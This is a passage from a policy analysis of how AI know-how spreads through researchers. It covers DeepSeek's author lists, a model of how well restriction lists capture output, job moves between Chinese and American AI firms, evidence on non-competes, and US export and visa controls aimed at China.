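DeepSeek seems to have had a different view of who mattered. Its R1 paper named 18 "core contributors" out of 194. Zegart and Johnston identify four of the 18 as Key Team members in their text but mark three in their list of names, and only Daya Guo appears in both. Even if all six people they identify were core contributors, the other 12 were outside the Key Team.

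A further complication is that DeepSeek still lists people who have left, with an asterisk beside their names. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) had already marked Fuli Luo as departed in December 2024, four months before Zegart and Johnston listed her in the Key Team. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) follows the same practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) no longer lists Luo, and it marks three of the other thirty Key Team members with asterisks.

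Luo's absence also means the 31 people in the update cannot be the same 31 named in 2025. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, so the group cannot grow, and at most 30 of the people named in 2025 are on the V4 paper. The two editions must therefore have counted at least one person differently. The core has still been very stable, though slightly less so than the matching totals suggest.

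### What the growing pool could mean

DeepSeek added well over a hundred authors in about a year. If it can do that and keep producing strong models, much of its labour may be replaceable. If a government restricted thirty people, the company might hire thirty more, and a foreign rival might recruit from those left unrestricted.

But the newcomers had to learn from somebody. The 31 may be valuable mainly because they train the others. If so, restricting them would matter most at the beginning. Once they have spent a year teaching, many more people have the same know-how, and a rival can hire any of them.

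The 356 also include people few would call AI specialists. The V3 paper has 197 authors, of whom 148 worked purely in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. The V4 paper still lists 48 business and compliance staff as authors, alongside about 270 researchers and engineers.

Some of the earlier growth came from a change in who got credit. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a policy brief on the first study, notes that DeepSeek's first paper named 53 contributors without listing them as authors. Forty of them became authors on later papers. The total also depends on which papers are counted. *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, from the newsletter techbuzzchina, found 391 authors across 27 DeepSeek papers.

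These counts don't show what any individual did. DeepSeek finished V4 even though at least four of the 2025 Key Team had left by the time the paper appeared, so it evidently didn't need all of them to stay to the end. But three of the four were credited for V4 and may have done important work before they left. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps describing team stability as a risk, according to techbuzzchina. He presumably thinks some of his staff would be hard to replace, but he hasn't said publicly which ones.

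### Looking for essential people in public records

The order of names on DeepSeek's papers is little help in identifying key personnel. The V4 paper lists its authors alphabetically by first name, so Anyi Xu comes before Liang, who runs the company. Someone who designed the model's architecture can get the same credit as someone who fixed a few bugs.

Linking a name to a career is harder still. The V4 paper lists two researchers called Yao Li and gives only initials for others, such as W. Zhang. OpenAlex's career records depend on matching each paper to the right W. Zhang, and some of the resulting careers look wrong. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes the drug company Pfizer, a cancer centre and a children's hospital. Among the Key Team, Dejian Yang is listed at Pharmaron, which does contract research for drug companies, and Jiashi Li at Hoshi University, a Japanese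 pharmacy school. Zhenda Xie is listed as having spent eight years split between the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a professional society for optics.

The most likely explanation for several of these careers is that OpenAlex has mixed up DeepSeek's engineers with other scientists of the same name, though people do change fields and a drug company may employ machine-learning researchers. Zegart and Johnston also found four authors who had apparently never studied, trained or worked in China. All four are in the research and engineering section of the V4 author list, which makes it doubtful that the profiles are complete or even theirs.

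Such errors could distort the main results. When OpenAlex wrongly gives a DeepSeek engineer the record of an established professor in America, it adds an American affiliation and many citations. The real number of people with US experience may therefore be below 80, and that group's high citation average may come partly from other people's work. The share of authors who have only worked in China could be higher than 53.5%. Errors also occur in the other direction, since someone who studied abroad without publishing there would look as if they had never left China.

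OpenAlex has almost no information about some of the researchers. In the first study, 22 of the 223 authors (10%) had no known affiliation. In the update, 85 of the 356 (24%) had none. Ten of the 22 did have a profile, with an average of 4.4 publications and 8.6 citations. Zegart and Johnston think these were probably junior staff, and most of them likely were. But an engineer who had spent ten years in industry keeping large computer clusters running might have the same thin record, and might know more than anyone else about why a big training run fails.

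Citations also lag too far behind the work to be much use. Zegart and Johnston collected their first data in February 2025, weeks after R1 came out, so the counts mostly reflected earlier work. Median citations across the pool then nearly tripled, which they attribute partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Everyone named on a much-cited paper gets the citations, however little they contributed. A list based on citations at that point would have missed people whose first important work was R1, and a year later it would have included people who had only a minor part in it.

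DeepSeek publishes much more than a secretive company would, which makes it easier for an outsider to identify its key researchers. Companies have good reason to conceal the methods that give them an advantage and the people who developed them. Some people also become important only after they leave, as A. Q. Khan did when he took European centrifuge technology to Pakistan.

Chinese officials can do better than this by asking DeepSeek's managers, who know who solves the difficult problems but also have reasons to mislead. Managers might leave a valued colleague off the list so they can attend a conference, or add someone they fear is about to resign. Foreign governments and international inspectors would depend much more on public records and intelligence.

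### The cost of a faulty list

We can estimate how much a poor list weakens the restrictions if we assume how unequal people's contributions are and how well the list-maker can judge them.

Suppose output follows a lognormal distribution, meaning the natural logarithm of each person's output follows a bell curve. Most people then produce modest amounts and a few produce a great deal. The spread s is the standard deviation of that logarithm. If s is 1, a person one standard deviation above the median produces about 2.7 times the median output.

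The list-maker gives everybody a score, also on a bell curve, and lists the top share p. The scores have a correlation of c with the logarithm of true output, so c is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. If one counts units of output instead of people, the bell curve of scores moves up by c × s, because the most productive people tend to have higher scores. The share of all output that comes from people on the list is then

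share of output on the list = 1 − Φ(z − c × s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point, and z is the cut-off score that leaves a share p above it. For 31 people out of 356, p is 8.7% and z is about 1.36.

| Assumed spread (s) | Perfect ranking (c = 1) | Half-good ranking (c = 0.5) | Random list (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
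| 0.5 | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 25% | 9% |
| 1.7 | 63% | 31% | 9% |

With s at 1, the 31 people on a perfect list (c = 1) produce 36% of the output, while the 31 on a half-good list (c = 0.5) produce only 20%. A government using the half-good ranking would have to restrict about 70 people to cover 36%. The value of c is an assumption, because nobody has a measure of true output at DeepSeek to compare a list with.

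*The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), by the statistician Alfred Lotka, provides some evidence on s. Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of scientists with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 have two and 11 have three. Under this rule, if no one writes more than 100 papers, the top 31 of 356 people write about 53% of the total, which is close to the lognormal result for a spread of 1.4.

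William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that publication rates among laboratory staff were roughly lognormal. He suggested that this happens because research output depends on several abilities multiplied together, such as choosing a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to write it up. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would produce about 25 times as much.

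DeepSeek's citations suggest a similar or larger spread. In a lognormal distribution with spread s, the average divided by the median equals e raised to the power s²/2. The first study's average of 1,059 and median of 249 imply an s of about 1.7. For the 2026 update, the Korean news site OhmyNews reports an average of 1,763 in *중국의 인재 파이프라인, 미국이 배우기 시작했다*, which together with the median of 681 implies an s of about 1.4.

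These figures probably exaggerate how unequally people contribute in their current jobs. Citations build up over a career, so a 45-year-old former professor will usually have far more than a 25-year-old engineer who contributes just as much to the next model. Lotka's figures include many people who published only once, while DeepSeek selects its staff and can let weak ones go. But paper counts give the same weight to a trivial result and a breakthrough, which could hide real differences. A spread of 1 is a reasonable guess for a selected team, but 0.5 or 1.5 would be hard to rule out.

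For the same reason, citations are weak evidence about which company depends on star researchers. OpenAI's safety report for its o1 model had 265 authors, and Zegart and Johnston found that they averaged 4,403 citations with a median of 338. They concluded that experience was more evenly spread at DeepSeek. OhmyNews goes further and warns that relying on one or two geniuses leaves an organisation vulnerable. But OpenAI may have hired more people who were already well-known academics, and their old papers would raise the average whether or not the company would struggle without these researchers.

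The waiting-time model can convert these shares of output into delays, assuming that each person's chance of passing a method to a rival is proportional to their output and ignoring rediscovery. Restricting a perfect list with 36% of the output would make the average wait for a method to reach a rival 56% longer. The half-good list would add 25%, and names drawn at random would add about 10%. If the wait was originally two months, even the perfect list would add only about five weeks. Rediscovery would reduce all of these delays.

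Output may also be the wrong way to rank people. If a rival lacks a rare speciality, the few people who have it matter more than prolific authors. The calculation only adds up output, so it misses these specialists, and author lists and citation counts don't identify them.

A faulty list also restricts the wrong people. With a correlation of 0.5, only about nine of the 31 people on the list would be among the true top 31, whatever the spread. The other 22 would lose some of their freedom to travel or change jobs for little benefit, while 22 of the most productive people would remain free to go.

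## Moves between AI companies

DeepSeek's author lists show who got credit for its models, but not how much the company loses, or a rival gains, when one of those people leaves. Job changes offer a rough test. If a few people hold most of the know-how, a company that loses them should fall behind and the company that hires them should catch up. If many of their colleagues know the same things, the old employer should carry on much as before, and the new one should gain little it couldn't get by hiring someone else.

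### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI lost two of its most senior technical leaders in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left in May and started Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September and founded Thinking Machines Lab the following February.

Investors evidently thought both were hard to replace. OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다* reports that Thinking Machines raised $2 billion within five months of its founding, at a valuation of $12 billion, and that Safe Superintelligence has raised a total of $3 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion. Investors were betting on the founders, and these valuations don't show that either company could build what OpenAI builds.

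OpenAI did not visibly fall behind. In December 2024, three months after Murati left, it announced o3, a reasoning model that did much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessor, o1. This is weak evidence, because much of the work on o3 had probably happened before she left. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI was still one of the leading developers two years later. It might have been further ahead if Murati and Sutskever had stayed, but it evidently had enough other people to remain competitive.

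In 2025, by contrast, Meta set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge, and recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals with the very large pay offers mentioned earlier. This is not a good test of whether a company can take the lead by hiring, because Meta also brought in new management, spent heavily on computing, and lost people. According to OhmyNews, Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's FAIR research laboratory, left at the end of 2025 and raised $1.03 billion for a start-up in Paris. A later Meta model could be good because of the added computing power, or bad because the recruits had not had time to become a team, even if they knew everything Meta hoped they knew.

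### From DeepSeek to Xiaomi

Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people in DeepSeek's Key Team, is the clearest Chinese example of a hire followed by a strong model. VietTimes' *“Thiên tài AI” 9X La Phúc Lỵ* says she moved from Alibaba's research institute to the investment firm High-Flyer in 2022, then to its offshoot DeepSeek, and in November 2025 to Xiaomi, a maker of phones and electric cars. She now runs MiMo, Xiaomi's team for large AI models.

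In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Some people thought it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4, but it was an early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi's*, a Reuters story that also confirms Luo's move. Xiaomi's next version beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several tests, but The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks* notes that those results were Xiaomi's own. Better evidence came in September, when Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest of any open-weight model.

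Xiaomi seems to credit Luo. It promoted her that month to its top job level, according to a LatePost report cited in TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026). When people asked why her team moved so fast, she cited her experience at DeepSeek, saying, "I saw it firsthand building DeepSeek R1." This sounds like tacit knowledge, since a paper can describe how a model works but probably won't teach a manager how to run a small team at that speed.

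It is hard to say how much of MiMo's success came from Luo's move. DeepSeek had already published the papers and weights of V3 and R1, so Xiaomi could learn a great deal from DeepSeek without hiring anyone. DeepSeek also listed Luo as departed in December 2024, about eleven months before she officially joined Xiaomi, so any unpublished knowledge she brought was probably getting old. She also didn't build the models alone. The Standard reports that her team had about 100 people, and that she credited AI agents with cutting work that used to take about 40 weeks to three or four.

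Selection bias is also a problem, since Luo is famous partly because MiMo did well. A former DeepSeek engineer who joined a company whose model did poorly would attract much less attention but would be just as relevant to the question.

DeepSeek finished V4 without her. Recruiters describe its staff as unusually stable. One said that core departures had been rare until one person recently left to start a company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That can't be quite right, since at least four of the Key Team had left by the time V4 appeared. Daya Guo, another member of the Key Team, reportedly joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Russian site Ferra.ru's *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, says that a ByteDance executive denied the reported pay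 of 100 million yuan and that nobody had confirmed the move.

### From ByteDance to Tencent

ByteDance has lost many more people than it is rumoured to have taken from DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's team for large AI models, in about a year, and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent and a smaller group to Alibaba. These totals are third-hand, since ChinaTechNews took them from the outlet Tech Planet, which took them from Jiemian News. But the report names three people who went to Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who led Seed's research on visual models and now heads a Tencent team working on models that handle images and video as well as text.

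Thirty hires can bring more know-how than one famous recruit. Tencent's included specialists in infrastructure, data engineering and visual computing, so the company may have acquired several kinds of expertise that have to work together, as Meta briefly did when it bought the Manus team. ByteDance's loss of 70 people is harder to judge without Seed's total headcount, because it would be a crisis for a team of 300 but ordinary turnover for a team of 3,000.

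Later models from the two companies won't settle the matter, because both reorganised during the same months. TMTPost's *AI人事变阵：阿里收权，腾讯整军，字节留人* (2026) reports that Tencent merged its language and multimodal departments in late July 2026 and put Yao Shunyu in charge. An unnamed source in Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan's Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* said the company was changing the multimodal team again within a month. ByteDance restructured Seed in August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

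Sometimes a reorganisation drives people out. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026, one day after hearing a plan to split his team by function, according to OhmyNews. If Qwen's models get worse, it could be because Lin left or because the plan was bad.

Researchers on Beijing's approval list don't need an exit permit to move between companies within China, such as from ByteDance to Tencent, and they take what they know with them. Huang Wenhao's career shows how widely knowledge can spread this way. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，知情人士称下一步或创业* (2026) reports that he worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and at a state-backed AI institute before joining the start-up 01.AI in 2023. There he led the training of a model that topped an international ranking of open models. He moved to ByteDance in August 2024, became head of model evaluation,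 and has now left, possibly to start a company.

The Chinese government may not object to researchers moving between Chinese companies, since their know-how stays in the country. But researchers who move teach their new colleagues, so officials would have to keep adding names to the list of restricted researchers to maintain its coverage.

Chinese employers can try to slow such moves with non-competes, which Chinese labour law allows for senior and technical staff for up to two years. Either ByteDance did not enforce them against the people who went to Tencent, or they did not work. The reports discuss pay much more than non-competes. ChinaTechNews says that one large company offered triple salaries to lure engineers from leading model start-ups, which then had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year to keep them.

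### Do the leaders stay in front?

The study of job records by Li and colleagues covers thousands of firms, so it comes closer than individual stories to showing whether hiring usually lets a company catch up. To estimate how strongly past AI hiring attracts more, they assumed that a firm's new AI hires are proportional to its accumulated AI hires raised to some power. A power of 1 means that a firm with twice the past hires gets twice the new ones. In the United States the estimate was 1.046, so doubling past hires slightly more than doubles new ones. In Southeast Asia it was 1.239, so doubling past hires multiplies new ones by about 2.4. For hiring outside AI, the estimate was slightly below 1 in every market.

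Leading employers therefore have an advantage in attracting AI staff, but many still lose their central place. Turnover among central firms was even higher in Europe and Southeast Asia than in the United States. Only 67% of central AI firms in Europe and 32% in Southeast Asia kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 91% and 80% of central firms outside AI.

When a firm became more central in the network by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly, shares plus net debt) was also about 2.3% higher the next year, after allowing for the size of its AI workforce, its assets and permanent differences between firms. This may be because new staff bring useful know-how from their old employers, but it may also be because growing companies find it easier to hire, or because investors like to see AI hires. The study does not measure how good the companies' models are.

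### Contracts, leave and lawsuits

Many American AI companies can do little to stop employees from joining a rival because they are in California, which has voided most non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes how this protection also covers people who signed elsewhere. In a 1998 case, an employee of a Maryland firm took a job in California, and the California court refused to enforce the Maryland non-compete. Many California employers use the clauses anyway, presumably because an unenforceable clause can still worry someone who hasn't asked a lawyer. The paper cites a finding that 58% of a sample of large California companies used them between 1992 and 2004.

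British courts will enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable. London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly imposed what is effectively garden leave, lasting six months for some AI developers and up to a year for senior researchers.

The waiting-time model gives an idea of what such a delay could achieve. Suppose everyone who holds a method must wait d years between leaving and starting at the rival. During the first d years the method can reach the rival only through rediscovery, at rate r. After that, the old rates apply:

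expected wait = (1 − e^(−rd)) / r + e^(−rd) / (qn + r) years

With the same invented numbers as before, the results are:

| Leave for every holder | 300 holders, easy to rediscover (r = 1) | 5 holders, hard to rediscover (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 days | 5 years |
| Six months | 175 days | 5.2 years |
| One year | 250 days | 5.5 years |

For widely held knowledge, a year's garden leave for everyone delays the rival more than permanently restricting 270 of the 300 holders, which delays it by 228 days. Garden leave works well here because nobody has to guess who is essential. For rare knowledge, it adds less than six months, while permanently restricting all five holders adds five years. Both results assume that the employer's garden leave covers every holder and that people on leave don't talk to their future colleagues.

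Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber then bought. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its vehicles. A court order or settlement can make a company return files and stop using a design. But an engineer who has seen five sensor designs fail will still avoid them in the next job, and courts can't easily distinguish the use of that knowledge from good judgement.

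Employers like non-competes because, as Marx and colleagues point out, a company can rarely tell whether a former employee has revealed a secret but can easily find out whether they have joined a competitor.

### The Michigan accident

The best-known evidence on how much non-competes reduce job changes comes from Michigan, which made them enforceable by mistake. The state had banned them in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the ban along with several other laws, apparently without anyone noticing the effect on non-competes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention them, and two Michigan lawyers later recalled that the change surprised them. The mistake makes the evidence more useful, because legislators normally change such rules for a reason that might itself affect how often people change jobs.

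*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors in Michigan with those in states that kept refusing to enforce non-compete clauses. The figures here come from the working-paper version (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008), which followed 98,468 inventors through 372,908 patents filed between 1960 and 2006. The researchers counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer in the same state.

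After 1985, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers at any given time, relative to inventors in the comparison states. The drop was larger for specialists. The rate fell by a further 12.4% for each standard deviation by which an inventor's patents were narrower in field, and by a further 11.0% for each standard deviation of firm-specific skill. The researchers measured firm-specific skill by how often an inventor's patents cited the employer's own earlier patents.

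Marx and colleagues had predicted this. Non-competes usually bar people from joining a set of competitors, not from working in a trade. A programmer with general skills can go to a bank or a hospital, but a speech-recognition scientist gets offers mostly from the companies the non-compete covers. People who train the largest AI models are in much the same position. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on the main stage of training.

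The drop was relative to inventors elsewhere, whose rate of changing jobs kept rising in the 1980s while the rate in Michigan levelled off. Michigan's rate then jumped in the late 1990s. One of the lawyers, Louis Rabaut, said that on a ten-point scale Michigan's enforcement went from 1 to 8 after the reform, then fell back to between 4 and 6 as judges tired of the cases. Employers also became less keen on the clauses when they realised that the rule that protected them from poaching also stopped them from recruiting from rivals. Patents are an incomplete record of careers, since they miss anyone who moves without patenting at both employers.

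If a non-compete cut everyone's rate of carrying a method to a rival by 19.8%, the average wait in the 300-person example would rise from 52 days to 63. The eleven-day gain is small, but it is about twice what the government gained by completely restricting 30 listed people.

Non-competes also drove some inventors out of Michigan. Marx and colleagues traced the careers of 540,780 American inventors and compared how likely they were to leave their state before and after 1985. The likelihood rose by 35% in Michigan and fell by 32% in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Those leaving Michigan went to such states, and the effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose work was more influential. The researchers also met an engineer who had worked for an internet-search firm in New York. When his employer threatened to sue over his non-compete, the competitor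 hiring him moved the job to California.

Others stayed and changed fields. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after the reform, and that those who did earned less, probably because their old skills were worth less in the new job. An AI researcher who waits out a non-compete in an unrelated field could similarly lose touch with current methods, in which case the old employer would keep some know-how from its rival only because that know-how was wasted.

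### Fewer moves, fewer inventions

Later studies examined whether restricting movement helps innovation. It could, since a company might spend more on research if its staff can't take the results to a competitor. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined every change in state enforcement between 1991 and 2014 and found that making noncompete clauses easier to enforce reduced patenting. TechTarget's *Study Noncompete agreements hurt job mobility innovation* puts the fall in high-value patents at as much as 19%. The paper's revised version, *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, reports that companies spent more on research but produced fewer inventions.

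Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, reached a similar conclusion by a similar method. In a summary for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, they report that five years after a typical tightening, the share of inventors changing employers had fallen by 31% and company patenting by about 14%. The declines were larger in settings likely to include AI companies. Patenting fell by 32% in young technical fields, compared with 13% in older ones, and job changes at venture-backed firms fell by 64%.

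Reinmuth and Rockall think patenting fell because companies learned less from each other. After a tightening, firms cited their own earlier patents more and other firms' patents less, as one would expect if they no longer gained tacit knowledge from new staff. Reinmuth and Rockall doubt that companies were keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, because process patents, which cover the inventions that are easiest to hide, did not fall more than product patents.

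Unlike the Michigan study of emigration, Reinmuth and Rockall found no meaningful increase in moves across state lines. Both results may be right, because Michigan went from a complete ban on noncompete agreements to enforcing them in one step, while most of the later changes were smaller and gave people less reason to move. A strict new limit on AI staff might be more like Michigan's change.

This evidence suggests that limits on movement slow the spread of capabilities, at least between companies in the same country. A government that imposed them to protect its lead over a foreign rival would mostly slow the spread of know-how among its own firms, and those firms would probably produce fewer inventions. Workers would also earn less. *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements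 lowers earnings, even for workers in neighboring states whose laws did not change.

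## American limits on sharing know-how with China

The United States tries to keep know-how from China by limiting what foreign nationals may learn inside the country, what Americans may do for certain Chinese factories, and which Chinese students and scientists may enter. This approach doesn't require stopping its own researchers from changing jobs at home. The rules select people by nationality or legal status, which officials can check far more easily than whether someone is essential. But nationality is a poor guide to what a person knows or where they will work in five years.

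### What a foreign colleague may learn

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explains the deemed export rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs*. A company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign colleague in America if sending it to the colleague's home country would require one. Controlled technology is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item on the government's control list. Some licence applications must include a plan for physical security, information security, staff screening and training.

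The rule exempts naturalised citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status. For everyone else, officials normally go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so they would treat a Chinese engineer who had become a permanent resident of Britain as British. Two Chinese engineers at the same company can therefore have different rights to the same information because only one has a green card. The green card holder can move back to China, but explaining controlled technology there would be an ordinary export and would need a licence.

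The bureau controls what a foreign employee learns after being hired, but it doesn't regulate the hiring itself. It applies the argument about tacit knowledge, reasoning that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

The rule does not cover published information or fundamental research. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. Requiring a licence would achieve little where a rival can read the paper. Since a presidential directive in 1985, American policy has also held that open research makes the country stronger, and that the government should classify work it needs to keep secret.

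The leading AI companies keep their best training methods secret, so those methods don't qualify as fundamental research. They still seem to fall outside the rule, because the control list has no general entry for know-how about training large AI models, though it does cover some know-how about designing and making chips. So a company apparently doesn't need to ask the government before teaching a new Chinese employee on a work visa how to keep a large training run stable.

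### A control on models that nobody enforces

The US government came closest to a general control on advanced AI models in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) described a rule covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials would normally have approved exports to a group of close allies and refused the rest.

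ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the rule required no licence for deemed exports of the weights, so foreign staff could have carried on as before. The rule controlled the movement of weights across borders and did not cover the skills of the people who had produced them.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A year later it still had not formally rescinded it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly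 because the government has five years to bring a case.

The Commerce Department can also restrict individual companies, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That order limited who could use finished models but did not restrict who could learn to train them.

No American rule appears to require AI company staff as a group to report foreign trips or to wait before joining a foreign employer. People with security clearances, including any AI researchers who hold them, already have to report private travel abroad. A government that wanted to extend this requirement to staff without clearances would have to decide whom to include, and DeepSeek's author lists illustrate how difficult that would be.

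### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate certain "high-risk activities of U.S. persons" as well as goods, as GAO explains. Commerce used this power in October 2022 against China's advanced chip industry. Under the new rule, Americans needed a licence to ship, transfer or service items for a Chinese factory, or to help somebody else do so, if they knew that the factory made chips above specified technical thresholds. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to repair a Dutch machine at such a factory in Wuhan, even if the machine had no American parts and was outside ordinary American export controls.

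Within days, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials withdrew staff from Chinese customers, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Naura, a large Chinese toolmaker, reportedly told American engineers to stop development work. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

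The firms could replace many of these people with colleagues of other nationalities. ASML said it expected a limited effect, and China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Chinese firms promoted local engineers, and some Americans moved to jobs the rule did not cover. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but AMEC's later annual reports listed him as Chinese. The rule also did not apply to the Taiwanese engineers who held senior technical posts at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

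Chinese factories went on to make more advanced chips in every category that the rule targeted. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined the products below. Smaller nanometre figures generally mean denser chips.

| Type of chip | The rule covered factories making | A later Chinese product |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16 or 14 nanometres and below | SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processor for a Huawei phone, August 2023 |
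| Flash memory | 128 layers or more | YMTC's chips with about 270 layers, early 2025 |
| Working memory (DRAM) | 18 nanometres and below | CXMT's 16-nanometre-class chips, early 2025 |

The rule evidently didn't stop progress, but it may have slowed it, since nobody knows what these factories would have made with American help. SMIC had already made a simpler 7-nanometre chip, for mining bitcoin, before the rule existed, so much of the necessary know-how was inside the company when the Americans left.

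The effect of losing people is even harder to separate from the effect of losing machines, because the same regulations restricted sales of American equipment, parts and software to the same factories. A Lam Research engineer with a Chinese passport would still have had trouble servicing a machine there, because the spare parts also needed a licence. The US-person rule had a separate effect mainly on Americans who worked for foreign toolmakers or for Chinese companies.

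The Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC lost American staff, and both roughly doubled their revenue between 2022 and 2024. Their growth doesn't show that they could easily do without the Americans, because the equipment controls had also taken away much of their foreign competition and given Chinese factories a reason to buy from them.

In October 2023 Commerce exempted individual Americans employed by companies based in the United States or in most allied countries. A speedup at Chinese factories after these people became available again would have been good evidence that their absence had mattered. But Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own equipment controls in the preceding months, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. From the record, I think the machines mattered more over several years, while the loss of people caused a short and expensive disruption.

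Commerce warned in May 2025 that under the US-person rule, Americans might need a licence to help train an AI model if they knew it was meant for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American who joins an ordinary Chinese AI company doesn't seem to need a licence for the job itself.

### Prosecutions and closed doors

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors increasingly used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funding agencies. MIT Technology Review later identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by late 2021. The government dropped its case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, in January 2022 and ended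 the programme a month later. Lawmakers called for its return in July 2025, according to the CNN report *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025).

The main visa limit, a 2020 presidential proclamation, barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to make civilian technology useful to the armed forces. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 science and engineering graduate students a year, or 16% to 27% of the usual intake from China. The rule depends on where applicants have studied or worked, so it may exclude a harmless mathematician from a military-linked university and admit someone from another university who later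 joins a weapons laboratory.

Newer measures are broader. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Universities have also become more cautious. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

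### What the limits did to careers

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire*. Some 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The team also tracked moves through affiliations on published papers, and found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in America and left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures increased by about 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China.

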